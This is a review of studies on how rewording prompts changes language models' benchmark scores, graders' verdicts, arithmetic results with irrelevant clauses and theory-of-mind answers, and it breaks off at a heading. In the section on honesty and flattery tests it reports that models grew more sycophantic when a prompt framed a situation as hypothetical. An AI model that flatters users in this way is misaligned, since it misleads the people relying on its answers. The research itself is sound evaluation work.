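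An average score can hide such changes because gains cancel losses. In the tests with *perturber*, swapping commonly confused words, such as "their" and "there", had almost no net effect on any model's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, but it changed about fifty of each model's answers.

The criticism also applies less to Kostić and colleagues than to Mizrahi and colleagues. Hua and colleagues reworded the instructions and answer formats, whereas Kostić and colleagues reworded the questions and kept the prompt format the same. A scoring program that rejects a form of answer would usually reject it both before and after the rewording, so the errors would largely cancel.

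On SQuAD, however, the size of the drop still depended on the scoring method. With synonyms, the 23 models lost an average of 4.2 points when only exact matches counted, but 1.8 points on a measure that credits similar meaning. The two scales are not quite comparable, but some of the answers that no longer matched exactly were evidently close to correct.

### Graders that respond to wording

A model that grades answers also needs instructions, and these can be worded in different ways. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) tested whether 25 models gave the same verdicts when the wording of these instructions changed but the statement to be graded did not. One pair of instructions was "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only." and "Is the following statement accurate? Answer with one word: YES or NO."

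#### Subtracting the grader's own noise

A grader may give different verdicts even on two identical prompts. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore gave each grader both wordings twice. They measured stability, the share of items that received the same verdict under different wordings, and subtracted the share that received the same verdict when the prompt was repeated. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same verdict on 100% of factual items when the prompt was repeated and on 95.6% when it was reworded, so rewording lowered its consistency by 4.4 percentage points.

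The expected result for one item follows from the probabilities of the verdicts. Let pₖ be the probability of verdict k under one wording and qₖ its probability under the other. Two verdicts under different wordings agree with probability Σpₖqₖ. Two verdicts under the same wording agree with probability Σpₖ² or Σqₖ², which average to ½(Σpₖ² + Σqₖ²). The difference is

Σpₖqₖ − ½(Σpₖ² + Σqₖ²) = −½Σ(pₖ − qₖ)²

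If a grader answers "yes" with probability 0.9 under one wording and 0.7 under the other, the result is −0.04, a loss of 4 points. The formula gives a negative result whenever the two probabilities differ, even slightly, so showing that the loss is not zero is of little interest. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore asked whether it was larger than 2 points.

| Task for the grader | Average loss from rewording | Clearly more than 2 points? |
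|---|---|---|
| Rate a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 | 18.1 points | yes |
| Decide whether a statement is true | 5.7 points | yes |
| Choose the response that people preferred | 4.5 points | not established |
| Choose the more relevant passage | 3.4 points | not established |

For the last column, the researchers treated models from the same company as related evidence, because such models probably share training data and methods. Seven of the 25 graders came from one company. If the researchers had counted every model as independent, all four tasks would have passed.

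Much of the effect on coherence comes from the five-point scale, on which a grader can easily move from 3 to 4. When the researchers reduced the ratings to "high" (4 or 5) and "low", the loss fell to 7.4 points but was still the largest of the four.

Noise can also make a grader look more robust than it is. One version of DeepSeek V4 Flash gave the same coherence rating on 63.0% of repeated prompts and 62.8% of reworded ones. This small difference is weak evidence that wording had no effect, because the ratings already changed on more than a third of the identical prompts, leaving little room for rewording to reduce agreement further. The averages therefore exclude every result where a grader gave the same rating to repeated prompts less than 90% of the time. Including these results would reduce the average loss of agreement on coherence from 18.1 to 15.8 points.

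The same thing happened when the researchers ran Claude Haiku 4.5 inside agent software instead of through a direct connection. On factual items, its agreement with itself fell from 100% to 91%, and the apparent drop from rewording shrank from 4.4 points to 1.0. The grader only seemed less sensitive to wording because it had become less reliable.

#### Comparison with human raters

These results are only a partial answer to Hua and colleagues, whose grader had the correct answer and only had to decide whether the reply matched it. That is much easier than rating the coherence of a summary. Hua and colleagues found that their ARC-Challenge results hardly changed when they replaced Gemini with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, but they did not reword the grader's instructions.

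Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, come closer to that test. They gave five models five versions each of various grading instructions, including some for comparing an answer with a correct one. They measured agreement between the versions with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Two raters who each say "yes" 90% of the time will agree on about 82% of items by chance, so if they agree on 90%, κ is only 0.44.

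When the researchers repeated the same prompts, κ was 0.89. After rewording, it averaged 0.40 across the models and tasks in their results table, although the paper's text gives 0.24. When the task was to score an answer from 1 to 5 by comparing it with a correct one, κ after rewording averaged 0.47, ranging from 0.20 for Qwen3-VL to 0.85 for GPT-oss-120B. So Hua and colleagues' solution can work, but it depends on the grader.

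As a human control, Subasic and colleagues also had ten freelancers rate 650 items using the same reworded instructions, and the freelancers' κ was 0.80. Earlier studies cited in the paper found that paraphrasing the guidelines lowered agreement between people too, by about 0.1.

The gap between people and models may be smaller than it looks. The paper converts the human figures to a scale from 0 to 1 without explaining how. Kappa can run from −1 to 1, and if the researchers simply rescaled that range, 0.80 corresponds to an ordinary κ of 0.60. People would still be ahead of most of the graders, but by much less.

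As with benchmark scores, averages could stay steady while individual verdicts changed. The correlation between a grader's scores and human scores differed by at most 0.02 between the original instruction and the best version. When a grader ranked four models on their answers to SQuAD questions, the five versions of the instruction produced very different orders, with an average τ of 0.18, but on one set of everyday dialogues all five produced the same order.

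### Tests of honesty, flattery and bias

Alignment evaluations test whether a model behaves as people want, for example by being honest or avoiding stereotypes. They often depend on a few carefully worded scenarios, so changing the wording could make a model look better or worse behaved.

Chataigner and colleagues studied this with BBQ, a benchmark that tests whether models rely on stereotypes when a text doesn't contain the answer. They paraphrased the texts in five ways and tested nine fairly small open models. Changing the voice of the sentences raised some models' bias scores by up to 2%. Replacing words with synonyms shifted the score of Gemma 3 12B by up to 8% but hardly changed the scores of several other models.

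A small exploratory project in 2026 used newer models and more kinds of change. It gave 14 models up to 26 variations of prompts that test honesty, willingness to persuade people of harmful things, and sycophancy, which is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The project repeated each original prompt 20 times to measure random variation. On the sycophancy prompts, nearly all the models' behavior changed more after a rewording than between repeats. The evidence on honesty and harmful persuasion was less clear, and there was no general pattern across models or kinds of change.

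The only consistent effect was that models were more sycophantic when the prompt presented the situation as hypothetical. Stronger models were less affected, though a few weak models accounted for most of that trend. But calling a situation hypothetical is hardly a neutral rewording, since a person might also answer a friend's real question more carefully than an imaginary one. The project used only two or three original prompts for each test, so its results can show that wording sometimes matters in alignment evaluations, but not how often.

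### Ways to check that a paraphrase is equivalent

All these results depend on the paraphrases being equivalent. Researchers have checked this in several ways, and every method lets some faulty paraphrases through.

#### Manual filtering

Mizrahi and colleagues had a person read every paraphrase that GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote. That person accepted about 90% of the instructions for the simple language tasks and 84% of those for the harder tasks. A second person checked 375 of them, and both accepted more than 85%. The researchers concluded that future users of their method need not check the paraphrases by hand. Skipping the check may be reasonable when averaging results over many phrasings, but not when drawing a conclusion from a model's failure on one of them. The two readers also checked only whether an instruction was coherent and fitted the task, so two accepted instructions could still differ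 in difficulty.

#### Linguistic rules

Automatic rules are good for catching structural mistakes in reworded instructions. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of their benchmark partly because one instruction had reversed the meaning of the answers, which made every grader look inconsistent. The new version automatically checks that both instructions in a pair allow the same answers and that neither reverses the question. But no such rule can establish that "factually correct" and "accurate" mean the same to a reader, and Bellibatlu and colleagues did not have people judge whether the paired instructions were equivalent.

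A model may also carry out a permitted change badly. In Chataigner and colleagues' study, human annotators rejected about a quarter of the paraphrases meant to change only the voice of a sentence. GPT-4o often left out substantial parts of the text.

#### Human ratings of equivalence

Subasic and colleagues asked three annotators whether each pair of instructions required the same evaluation task. The average rating was 76 out of 100, and the annotators largely agreed. In one pair, the grader judges whether a response is "understandable" under one instruction and "clear and easy to comprehend" under the other. A dense legal letter might well be understandable without being easy to comprehend, so a careful grader could answer yes under the first instruction and no under the second. People who compare two instructions side by side may overlook a difference that only matters in borderline cases.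 They would be more likely to notice it if they applied both instructions to real examples.

#### A model's verdict or a similarity score

Automatic checks take little effort, but they can make surprising mistakes. The judge in the *perturber* study accepted a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that began "Why did the capital of France". Similarity scores, which compare numerical representations of two texts, are often too coarse. Chataigner and colleagues found that one widely used score was high for nearly all their paraphrases, good or bad. In Subasic and colleagues' study, the average similarity of the instructions was between 0.92 and 0.95, while agreement between the verdicts ranged from 0 to 0.7. Similarity did not predict which instructions would produce the same verdicts, though it could hardly have done so over such a narrow range.

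#### The tested model's own paraphrases

In *From Form(s) to Meaning*, Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2024) avoid some of these problems by asking the tested model to write the paraphrases. If the model produces a second wording as equivalent to the first, it should give the same answer to both, even if other people wouldn't consider them equivalent. They tested GPT-3.5 this way and also repeated the original questions to measure random variation.

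Some of the questions asked who had won a certain Olympic medal in women's downhill skiing. GPT-3.5 gave the same answer 88.9% of the time when a question was repeated, but only 61.5% of the time when the question was put in GPT-3.5's own paraphrase. For the 1988 bronze medal, for example, it named Brigitte Oertli in reply to the original question and Karin Dedler in reply to the paraphrase. These questions all used the same template, so the researchers could check by hand that the paraphrase was sound.

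This is strong evidence of inconsistency in GPT-3.5, because neither someone else's wording nor random variation can explain most of it. But the method only works if the model can paraphrase. On a reading comprehension test, GPT-3.5 sometimes ignored the passage or answered the question instead of rewording it, so Ohmer and colleagues had to leave those results out. The method can also miss a misunderstanding that affects both versions. A model that wrongly treats two words as synonyms may swap them, give the same answer twice and appear consistent.

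## Arithmetic problems with an irrelevant clause added

A researcher can also keep a question's wording and add a fact that should not change the answer. School arithmetic suits this method because the answers are easy to check. The method avoids doubts about whether two synonyms mean the same thing, but it works only if a sensible reader, as well as the researcher, would consider the added fact irrelevant.

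### Ages, neighbours and shoe sizes

In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) built GSM-IC, an early dataset of this kind, by inserting one irrelevant sentence before the question in 100 problems from GSM8K. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, and the solver has to find Jessica's current age. Claire is 18 now, so Jessica is 24.

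The inserted sentence, which isn't needed to solve the problem, states that twenty years ago Claire's father was three times as old as Jessica. Together with the rest of the problem, it implies that Jessica was 4 and the father 12 at the time, so he is now 32, only 14 years older than Claire.

The researchers produced 58,052 such problems from templates and tested a sample of 4,000. They checked by hand that the added sentences were acceptable English and did not affect the answers. These sentences varied in topic, the people they named and the size of their numbers. The main model tested was Codex, a now very old OpenAI model. With step-by-step reasoning, it solved 95.0% of the original problems and 72.4% of the altered ones.

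| Feature of the inserted sentence | Codex's accuracy with it | Codex's accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic as the problem | 63.1% | 80.7% |
| Names someone connected to a character ("Jeanne's father") | 68.3% | 76.6% |
| Number similar in size to those in the problem | 70.2% | 74.6% |

Added sentences on topics close to the problem lowered scores the most, but Codex lost about 14 points even when the added sentence was about something like a person's shoe size. Those errors are hard to defend as reasonable readings of the question.

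Some of the errors did not involve the added number. In one problem, a bar of soap costs $8 and lasts Maria two months, so a year's supply is six bars for $48. Codex got this right, but when the problem also included a sentence about a neighbour who buys shampoo every 10 months, it multiplied $8 by 12 and answered $96.

When Codex answered each altered problem 20 times, at least one answer was correct for 99.7% of the problems, and the most common answer was correct for 88.1%. Telling the model to "feel free to ignore irrelevant information" raised its accuracy on a single attempt from 72.4% to 77.8%. These results suggest that its errors came more from failures of performance than from a lack of competence.

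Shi and colleagues also found that Codex solved only 6 of the 100 original problems no matter which sentence was inserted. This is a very strict measure, because the sample had about 40 versions of each problem. A solver with an independent 98% chance of getting each version right would get all 40 right for only about 45% of the problems.

### New names and numbers

In a better-known study, *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with gaps for names and numbers, and filled each template in 50 different ways. Changing a number changes the correct answer.

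Most of the models did worse on the new versions. Gemma 2 9B, for example, solved 87% of the 100 originals and 79.1% of the new versions, and its scores on its best and worst sets of 100 differed by more than 12 points. GPT-4o hardly changed, scoring 95.0% on the originals and 94.9% on the new versions. Scores varied somewhat even when only the names were different. Mirzadeh and colleagues write that they would not expect this variation from a schoolchild who understood the mathematics, but they did not test any children.

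Desi Ivanova and two colleagues objected that many of the drops could be due to chance. The score on the originals comes from only 100 questions, and a model whose true accuracy is 87% would often score up to 6 or 7 points higher or lower on a set of that size. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the drops are not statistically significant on their critics' assumptions, but they reject the assumptions. In their view, answering a question is not like tossing a weighted coin. For an original problem o and a version x with new names, an ideal reasoner would have

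P(x correct | o correct) = 1 and P(x correct | o wrong) = 0

Changing the name in a problem from Maria to Elena doesn't change whether a person can solve it. Mirzadeh and colleagues grant that people sometimes make mistakes too, but believe this is very rare on problems this simple.

A newer model comes close to this ideal. In *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, Kutakh (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,000 pairs of original and altered problems. Its accuracy fell from 97.9% to 96.6%. It solved 18 problems only in the original version and 5 only in the altered version. Kutakh had no human control group, so the study doesn't show whether schoolchildren would be more consistent.

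### Smaller kiwis

In the Apple study, a second dataset called GSM-NoOp attracted the most attention. "NoOp" is short for "no operation", because the added statements require no calculation. In the best-known problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The question is how many kiwis he has. Size doesn't affect the count, so the answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five smaller ones and answered 185.

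| Model (2024) | Without the added statement | With it | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 77.4% | 15.3 |
| o1-mini | 94.5% | 66.0% | 28.5 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 63.1% | 31.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88.3% | 30.0% | 58.3 |
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7% | 18.0% | 62.7 |

These drops are much too large to be due to chance. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models had been trained on similar problems where such a remark did require subtraction, and that the models copied the step without understanding it. They concluded that the models' reasoning was probably closer to sophisticated pattern matching than to real logical reasoning.

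They also tried putting eight solved problems from GSM-NoOp in the prompt, each with an added statement that the solution didn't use, but Llama 3 8B did no better and Phi-3 did slightly worse. This is some of the best evidence for their conclusion, because a person who had assumed that every fact mattered would probably notice after eight examples that some did not. But both models were small even for 2024, and in the GSM-IC experiments, a single worked example with an irrelevant sentence raised Codex's accuracy from 72.4% to 76.8%.

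### Why a solver may use the extra fact

The main objection to this conclusion is that subtracting the five kiwis may be reasonable. By Grice's maxim of relevance, a reader may assume that the writer mentioned the small kiwis for a reason, perhaps because Oliver doesn't keep them. School arithmetic problems encourage this assumption because they seldom contain unnecessary numbers. *Word problems*, a review of research on what makes these problems difficult, reports that extra information makes students less accurate because they believe they should use all the numbers.

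The wording of some GSM-NoOp problems makes the assumption even more natural. In one, Liam buys 24 erasers at $6.75 each, 10 notebooks at $11 each and some paper for $19, which comes to $291. The solver has to find today's total, "assuming that due to inflation" everything cost 10% less a year ago. o1-preview took 10% off and answered $261.90, which is wrong because the prices given are this year's. Still, "assuming that" normally introduces something the solver is supposed to use.

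Another problem involves 10 loaves at $9 each and 10 muffins at $3 each. The question is how much more the loaves cost than the muffins "if we plan to donate" three loaves and two muffins. The answer is $60, because donating items doesn't change what they cost. o1-preview and o1-mini left out the donated items and answered $39. A person could easily do the same, since the "if" clause would otherwise have no purpose in the question.

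#### The difficulty of writing a fair distractor

Good irrelevant statements are hard to write. In *Iterative LLM-Based Generation and Refinement of Distracting Conditions in Math Word Problems*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 Turbo add them to GSM8K problems and then check the results. In one of the failed attempts they report, Betty is saving for a $100 wallet. She has half the money, her parents give her $15 and her grandparents give her twice as much as her parents, so she needs another $5. The model added a supposedly irrelevant statement that her grandparents later gave her $2 for good grades, which changes the answer to $3.

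In one successful example, Albert eats two large pizzas with 16 slices each and two small ones with 8 slices each. The added fact is that a medium pizza has 12 slices. This is closely related to the story, but Albert has no medium pizza, so few readers would think it changes the total of 48 slices.

Yang and colleagues criticise the sentences in GSM-IC as too easy to ignore. Claire's father, for instance, clearly has nothing to do with a question about Jessica's age. They want distractors tied more closely to the problem, but a closer connection may also give the solver a better reason to use the fact. Llama 2 7B's accuracy fell from 62.0% to 40.2% on their own dataset, a larger drop than on two similar datasets. They take this as a sign of quality, but faulty items like the one about Betty would also produce a large drop.

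### A re-run with audited distractors

In March 2026, researchers re-ran the GSM-NoOp experiment to test how much of the drop came from added statements that might be relevant. Apple had released GSM-Symbolic but not GSM-NoOp, so the researchers made their own version.

1. They took 1,000 problems from GSM-Symbolic, 10 versions of each of the 100 templates.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a plausible but irrelevant statement with a number for each problem, using the three published GSM-NoOp examples as a guide. This produced 945 usable problems.
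3. Two models, Claude Opus and GPT-5.5, labelled each statement as truly irrelevant, ambiguous or actually relevant.
4. For the main analysis, the researchers kept only the 117 problems whose statements GPT-5.5 had labelled truly irrelevant.
5. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 solved the problems after seeing eight worked examples, as in the original study.

One statement that passed the audit adds that four of the boys in a problem are siblings of some of the girls, which doesn't change the number of children. A rejected statement corrects the value of three of a basketball player's baskets from three points each to two, and a solver counting points would be right to use that correction.

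On the full set of 945 problems, accuracy fell by about as much as in 2024. On the 117 audited problems, it fell by only 0 to 2 points, and none of these drops was statistically distinguishable from zero. The re-run used the version of GPT-4o that was current when the original paper came out, so its large drop disappeared because the problems were different, not because the model had improved.

#### How far the auditors agreed

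Claude Opus was much less strict than GPT-5.5, accepting 36% of the statements compared with 12%. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was low (κ = 0.32), though much of the disagreement may come from the difference in strictness.

Suppose that κ refers to a simple choice between keeping and rejecting a statement. Two auditors who kept 12% and 36% at random would agree on about 61% of the statements, mostly because they would both reject so many. A κ of 0.32 then means that they actually agreed on

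0.61 + 0.32 × (1 − 0.61) ≈ 0.73

or 73% of them. From these figures, Claude Opus must have accepted roughly 100 of the 117 statements that GPT-5.5 accepted. The two models largely agreed on the clearest cases and disagreed about how much doubt to allow. The result of the re-run also did not depend on which auditor the researchers used, since the drops were indistinguishable from zero on the statements that Claude Opus accepted too.

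#### Weaknesses of the re-run

The re-run can't show how many of Apple's own problems were ambiguous. The similar drop on the unaudited problems suggests that the two datasets were alike, but different faults could have produced drops of the same size. Researchers could count the ambiguous problems only if GSM-NoOp were released.

A more serious problem is that models rather than people judged which statements were relevant. GPT-5.5 may have labelled a statement ambiguous because the model itself tended to use the number. If other models share this tendency, the audit would have removed the problems that models get wrong, including ones that people find clear.

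The audit seems to have removed some fair problems. One rejected statement gives the price at which some goods were on sale last month. It closely resembles the remark about last year's prices in Liam's problem, and a careful reader looking for the current price can ignore both. Filtering may therefore have removed hard problems along with ambiguous ones.

The audited set is also small. For a model with a true accuracy of 95%, the margin of error on 117 problems is

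1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05 / 117) ≈ 0.04

or about 4 points either way. It is probably somewhat wider, because some of the problems come from the same template. A real drop of a few points could easily go unnoticed. A drop of 30 points could not, so the re-run is good evidence that clearly irrelevant statements don't have the dramatic effect reported in 2024, at least on these three models.

### Filler of the same length

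An added clause makes a problem longer and often adds a number, and either change could cause errors regardless of what the clause says. Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, separated these effects. For each distracting clause, they wrote a neutral filler clause with the same number and made the two versions of the problem equally long by adding phrases such as "as noted". A filler for the kiwi problem could mention that Oliver's orchard is on Route 5. They also tested fillers without numbers and problems with an extra clause that required one more calculation.

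| Clause added to the problem | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler without a number | −1.0 | −0.3 | −0.5 |
| Filler with the same number as the distracting clause | −5.2 | −7.6 | −2.1 |
| Distracting clause | −17.1 | −30.3 | −15.6 |
| Clause that requires another calculation | −3.8 | −9.8 | −4.0 |

The figures are changes in accuracy, in percentage points, when the models reasoned step by step. Llama started at 95.0%.

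Length alone had almost no effect. Including a number in neutral filler hurt performance somewhat, and that loss is hard to explain as a reasonable interpretation of the problem, because the filler gives the solver no reason to calculate anything. But most of the drop came from the content of the distracting clause. Llama even did much better when it had to do an extra calculation than when it had to leave one out.

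This pattern fits both explanations of the kiwi error. A model that matches patterns might subtract whenever a phrase resembles one that called for subtraction in its training data. A model that treats every statement as relevant would also respond to the clause's content rather than its length.

Qu and Gomes then looked for where in Llama the error arises. The model processes text in 80 successive layers, each of which updates its internal representation of the text. They gave Llama a problem with a distracting clause, which it normally got wrong. Then, one layer at a time, they replaced its representation of the problem with the one from the filler version, which it solved correctly. The replacement fully restored the probability of the correct answer at layers up to 22, but had almost no effect by layer 36.

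The error therefore becomes fixed between these layers. In separate tests, Qu and Gomes had found that Llama also determines which operations to carry out in these layers, before it fills in the numbers. They then doubled the output of 134 attention heads in these layers that worked against using the distracting clause. Attention heads are components that carry information from one part of the text to another. Llama then solved 51% of the problems it had previously got wrong, compared with 19% when they doubled the output of a similar number of randomly chosen heads from other layers.

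So Llama read the numbers correctly but made the wrong plan. This doesn't show whether the plan was unreasonable, because a person who thinks Oliver discards his small kiwis would also make a different plan and then calculate correctly.

The clauses could still be ambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 proposed three for each template, and the researchers chose one that seemed both plausible and irrelevant. They didn't give the problems to people, and the models they tested date from 2024.

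### How people handle irrelevant facts

Psychologists studied irrelevant information in arithmetic problems long before language models existed. Shi and colleagues cite studies from 1979 onwards in which such information made some children, and even adults, less accurate. *Inhibitory control and academic achievement*, a study of university students, describes earlier research on children who were poor at solving problems. These children tended to remember less of the important information than other children did, and more of what they were supposed to ignore.

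Not every study finds an effect. Hickendorff (2021), in *The Demands of Simple and Complex Arithmetic Word Problems*, tested 444 Dutch pupils from third to sixth grade. In one problem, 684 people enter a cycling race and 248 drop out, and the pupils work out how many finish. Another version adds that the contestants come from 10 countries. Hickendorff expected the extra numbers to make the problems harder, especially for younger pupils, but accuracy did not differ between the two versions in any grade.

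These pupils may have had an easier test than the models. It is hard to see how anyone would use the 10 countries in a calculation, so this addition is more like Qu and Gomes's filler than the small kiwis. Some of the other additions were more tempting. In one problem, Linda earns €37 a day for four days and buys a box of DVDs for €24, which leaves her with €124. In the altered version, the box contains 3 DVDs, and a careless pupil might multiply €24 by 3.

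Children also take shortcuts. Hickendorff describes earlier research with problems such as this: Brian lives 17 km from school and Sylvia lives 8 km from the same school, so how far apart do they live? Experienced pupils tend to subtract and answer 9 km, without considering that the two might live on opposite sides of the school. This looks very much like the pattern matching that Mirzadeh and colleagues found in models, yet few teachers would conclude from it that the pupils can't reason.

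#### Students and GPT-4 on the same problems

In *Can Language Models Rival Mathematics Students?*, Nikolaiev, Stathopoulos and Teufel (2024) gave the same reworded problems to people and models. They wrote five versions of each of 25 problems about counting possibilities. One original problem is to find how many ways three girls can divide nine identical pearls, if some of the girls may get none. The answer is 55, the number of ways to choose two of 11 positions in a row for dividers, with pearls in the other nine. In the version with irrelevant information, the girls are also professional divers who can hold their breath for 8 to 10 minutes.

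The human control group consisted of 35 Ukrainian students aged 13 to 18, all with experience of mathematics competitions. Each student attempted one version of every problem. GPT-4 attempted each version five times.

| Version of the problems | GPT-4 | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 82% | 78% |
| With irrelevant information | 77% | 64% |
| Retold as a longer story | 70% | 74% |
| In the formal language of textbooks | 94% | 63% |

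Nikolaiev and colleagues conclude that changes to the wording significantly affect models but not people. In their own figures, however, scores on problems with irrelevant information fell by 5 points for GPT-4 and 14 for the students. Neither drop was statistically significant, and with so few problems the difference between them could be chance. The significant differences for GPT-4 were all in comparisons with the textbook versions, on which it did unusually well. The students' scores also include only the best five of the seven in each group, which overstates how well people did.

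One of the longer stories does show a clear difference between GPT-4 and people. A knight has to travel from one town to another through a third, where he will fetch his horse. He has a choice of three roads for the first part of the journey, five roads for the second, and seven horses. The question is how many ways he can make the journey. GPT-4 failed all five times because it multiplied by the number of horses and got 3 × 5 × 7 = 105. All five of the students whose scores counted gave the expected answer of 15, so the problem was evidently clear enough to people, although a defender of the model could argue that the writer must have mentioned the horses for a reason.

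## False-belief stories with a see-through container

In another well-known group of experiments, researchers change a fact in a short story about somebody's beliefs. Unlike the facts added in the arithmetic experiments, this change alters the correct answer.

### Two tests of false belief

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people know, believe and want. Psychologists often test it with a story in which a character believes something false, because a child who simply reports the facts will give the wrong answer.

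In the unexpected-contents task, a child discovers that a crayon box holds sweets, then has to predict what somebody who hasn't looked inside will expect to find. The correct answer is crayons. In the unexpected-transfer task, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. Sally will look in the basket, where she left it. Children develop the ability to reason about such false beliefs between about four and six, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026), a review of research on how these models work.

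In 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski tested language models on both tasks. In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She has never seen the bag before and can't see inside it, but she reads the label. Kosinski measured how likely GPT-3.5 was to continue three sentences with "popcorn" or "chocolate".

| Sentence to continue | Popcorn | Chocolate |
|---|---|---|
| Sam opens the bag and can see that it is full of … | 100% | 0% |
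| Sam believes that the bag is full of … | 0% | 99% |
| Sam is delighted to have found the bag, and she loves eating … | 14% | 82% |

GPT-3.5 ranked the right word highest each time. Completing the sentence about what Sam loves eating requires an extra inference. She is pleased to find a bag that she thinks is full of chocolate, so she presumably likes chocolate.

In the transfer story, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves for school. Mark moves the cat to a box and leaves for work. John comes back, not knowing what happened while he was away. GPT-3.5 gave "basket" a probability of 98%, both for where John thinks the cat is and for where he will look for it.

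Kosinski concluded that the best models did about as well as nine-year-old children. For a later version of the study, published in 2024, a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote 40 new stories so that models couldn't have memorised them. Keller and Eisenmann report that GPT-4 solved about as many of these as six-year-olds do.

Kosinski argued that, given such results, researchers must either accept that the models have theory of mind or reconsider the validity of tests that psychologists have used on children for decades.

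### Ullman's eight changes

Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, rejects this choice. A test can be valid for children, who have far less language to learn from, without being valid for a model. People take into account how behaviour is produced. If they know that a sensor triggers a recorded "have a nice day", they can ignore the recording, though ignoring the same words from a person would be rude.

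Ullman also disputed that GPT-3.5 really passed the tests. He made four changes to the story about Sam and four to the story about John, and measured the probabilities again.

The best-known change makes the bag transparent. The bag is full of popcorn, but its label reads "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag before, finds it and reads the label. Since she can see the popcorn, she should know what is inside. But when GPT-3.5 completed a sentence about what she believes, it assigned "chocolate" a probability of 95% and "popcorn" 0%. For a sentence about what she loves eating, it assigned "popcorn" 58% and "chocolate" 36%.

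In the table, the old answer is the one that was right before the change, which is "chocolate" for Sam and the cat's original place for John. The other figure in each cell is the probability of "popcorn" for Sam and "box" for John.

| Change to the story | What the character believes: old answer / popcorn or box | What Sam loves eating or where the man will look: old answer / popcorn or box |
|---|---|---|
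| The bag is transparent | 95% / 0% | 36% / 58% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% / 0% | 78% / 15% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her that the bag holds popcorn | 97% / 2% | 81% / 13% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% / 10% | 63% / 35% |
| The cat moves from a glass chest to a transparent box | 94% / 0% | 90% / 2% |
| The cat sits on the basket and later on the box, and John looks around the room | 97% / 0% | 74% / 25% |
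| Mark phones John to tell him that he will move the cat | 97% / 0% | 94% / 3% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% / 1% | 54% / 43% |

GPT-3.5 preferred the old answer in 15 of the 16 cases. In the story with the glass chest, it did so even when Ullman added that John looks carefully around the room. It also failed when the containers were opaque but the cat's tail stuck out of the box.

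#### Changed facts, not changed wording

All eight changes alter the correct answer, not just the wording. Seven change what a character sees, reads, hears or does, and the eighth asks about a different person. In every version, the answer follows from the same principle, that people's beliefs depend on what they have seen and learned. Ullman describes the changes as "small perturbations that shouldn't matter to an entity that has ToM" (theory of mind), though such an entity should change its answer in response to them.

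GPT-3.5's answers were therefore too stable, which is the reverse of the mistake in the rewording experiments. BERT made a similar mistake with the pronoun puzzle about Alice and Jade, choosing Alice whether "she" had good luck or a red turban.

The changes also differ in size. Ullman made the bag transparent by adding one sentence and removing another, but the version in which Sam fills the bag is almost a new story.

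Some of the stories are unclear. If Sam can neither read the label nor see into the bag, she has no reason to believe anything about its contents, so the sentence about her belief has no good ending. In the story with the phone call, Ullman kept the remark that John doesn't know what happened while he was away, although Mark had told John what he planned to do. In the story about Mark, the same remark applies to both men, so a reader who follows Grice's maxim of relevance might suspect that somebody else moved the cat after Mark left.

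Ullman gives only one story for each change, so his results show that GPT-3.5 could fail in these ways but not how often it did. He argues that such failures should outweigh a good average score.

#### An accidental double space

In an earlier version of the paper, Ullman reported that GPT-3.5 was also wrong about what Sam loves eating when the bag is transparent. He later found that his prompt contained two spaces instead of one before "Sam finds the bag". With the extra space, chocolate was ahead of popcorn by 53% to 39%, but popcorn was ahead with a single space. (The paper prints both figures as chocolate's, but the 39% evidently belongs to popcorn.)

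The accidental extra space did not change the meaning of the prompt, but it lowered the probability of the right word by 19 points, which was enough to reverse a close answer. A shift of that size would not have reversed the answer about what Sam believes, where the model preferred the wrong word, "chocolate", by 95 points.

### The same changes in more stories

In *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023) applied Ullman's changes to Kosinski's stories more systematically, as part of a study of six tasks. Their title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language. They concluded that the models had some theory-of-mind abilities, but that these were far from robust.

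GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both scored 18.8% on unexpected-contents stories with a transparent container, so Ullman's result from a single story about a transparent bag was evidently not a fluke. Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024) took this figure as the starting point for their own experiment in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*.

### People and models on the same altered stories

Ullman assumed that anyone with theory of mind would find the altered stories easy. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) checked this assumption as part of a larger comparison in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*.

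People and models made almost no mistakes on ordinary transfer stories, including newly written ones. The test also had control stories in which the second character moves a different object, but in both kinds of story the right answer is the place where the first character left the object. A model could therefore get full marks by always naming that place, without tracking anyone's beliefs. Ullman's changes are useful because they make this strategy fail.

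Strachan and colleagues added the stories with a see-through container after a reviewer asked for variations that a model couldn't pass by matching a familiar pattern.

#### How the control worked

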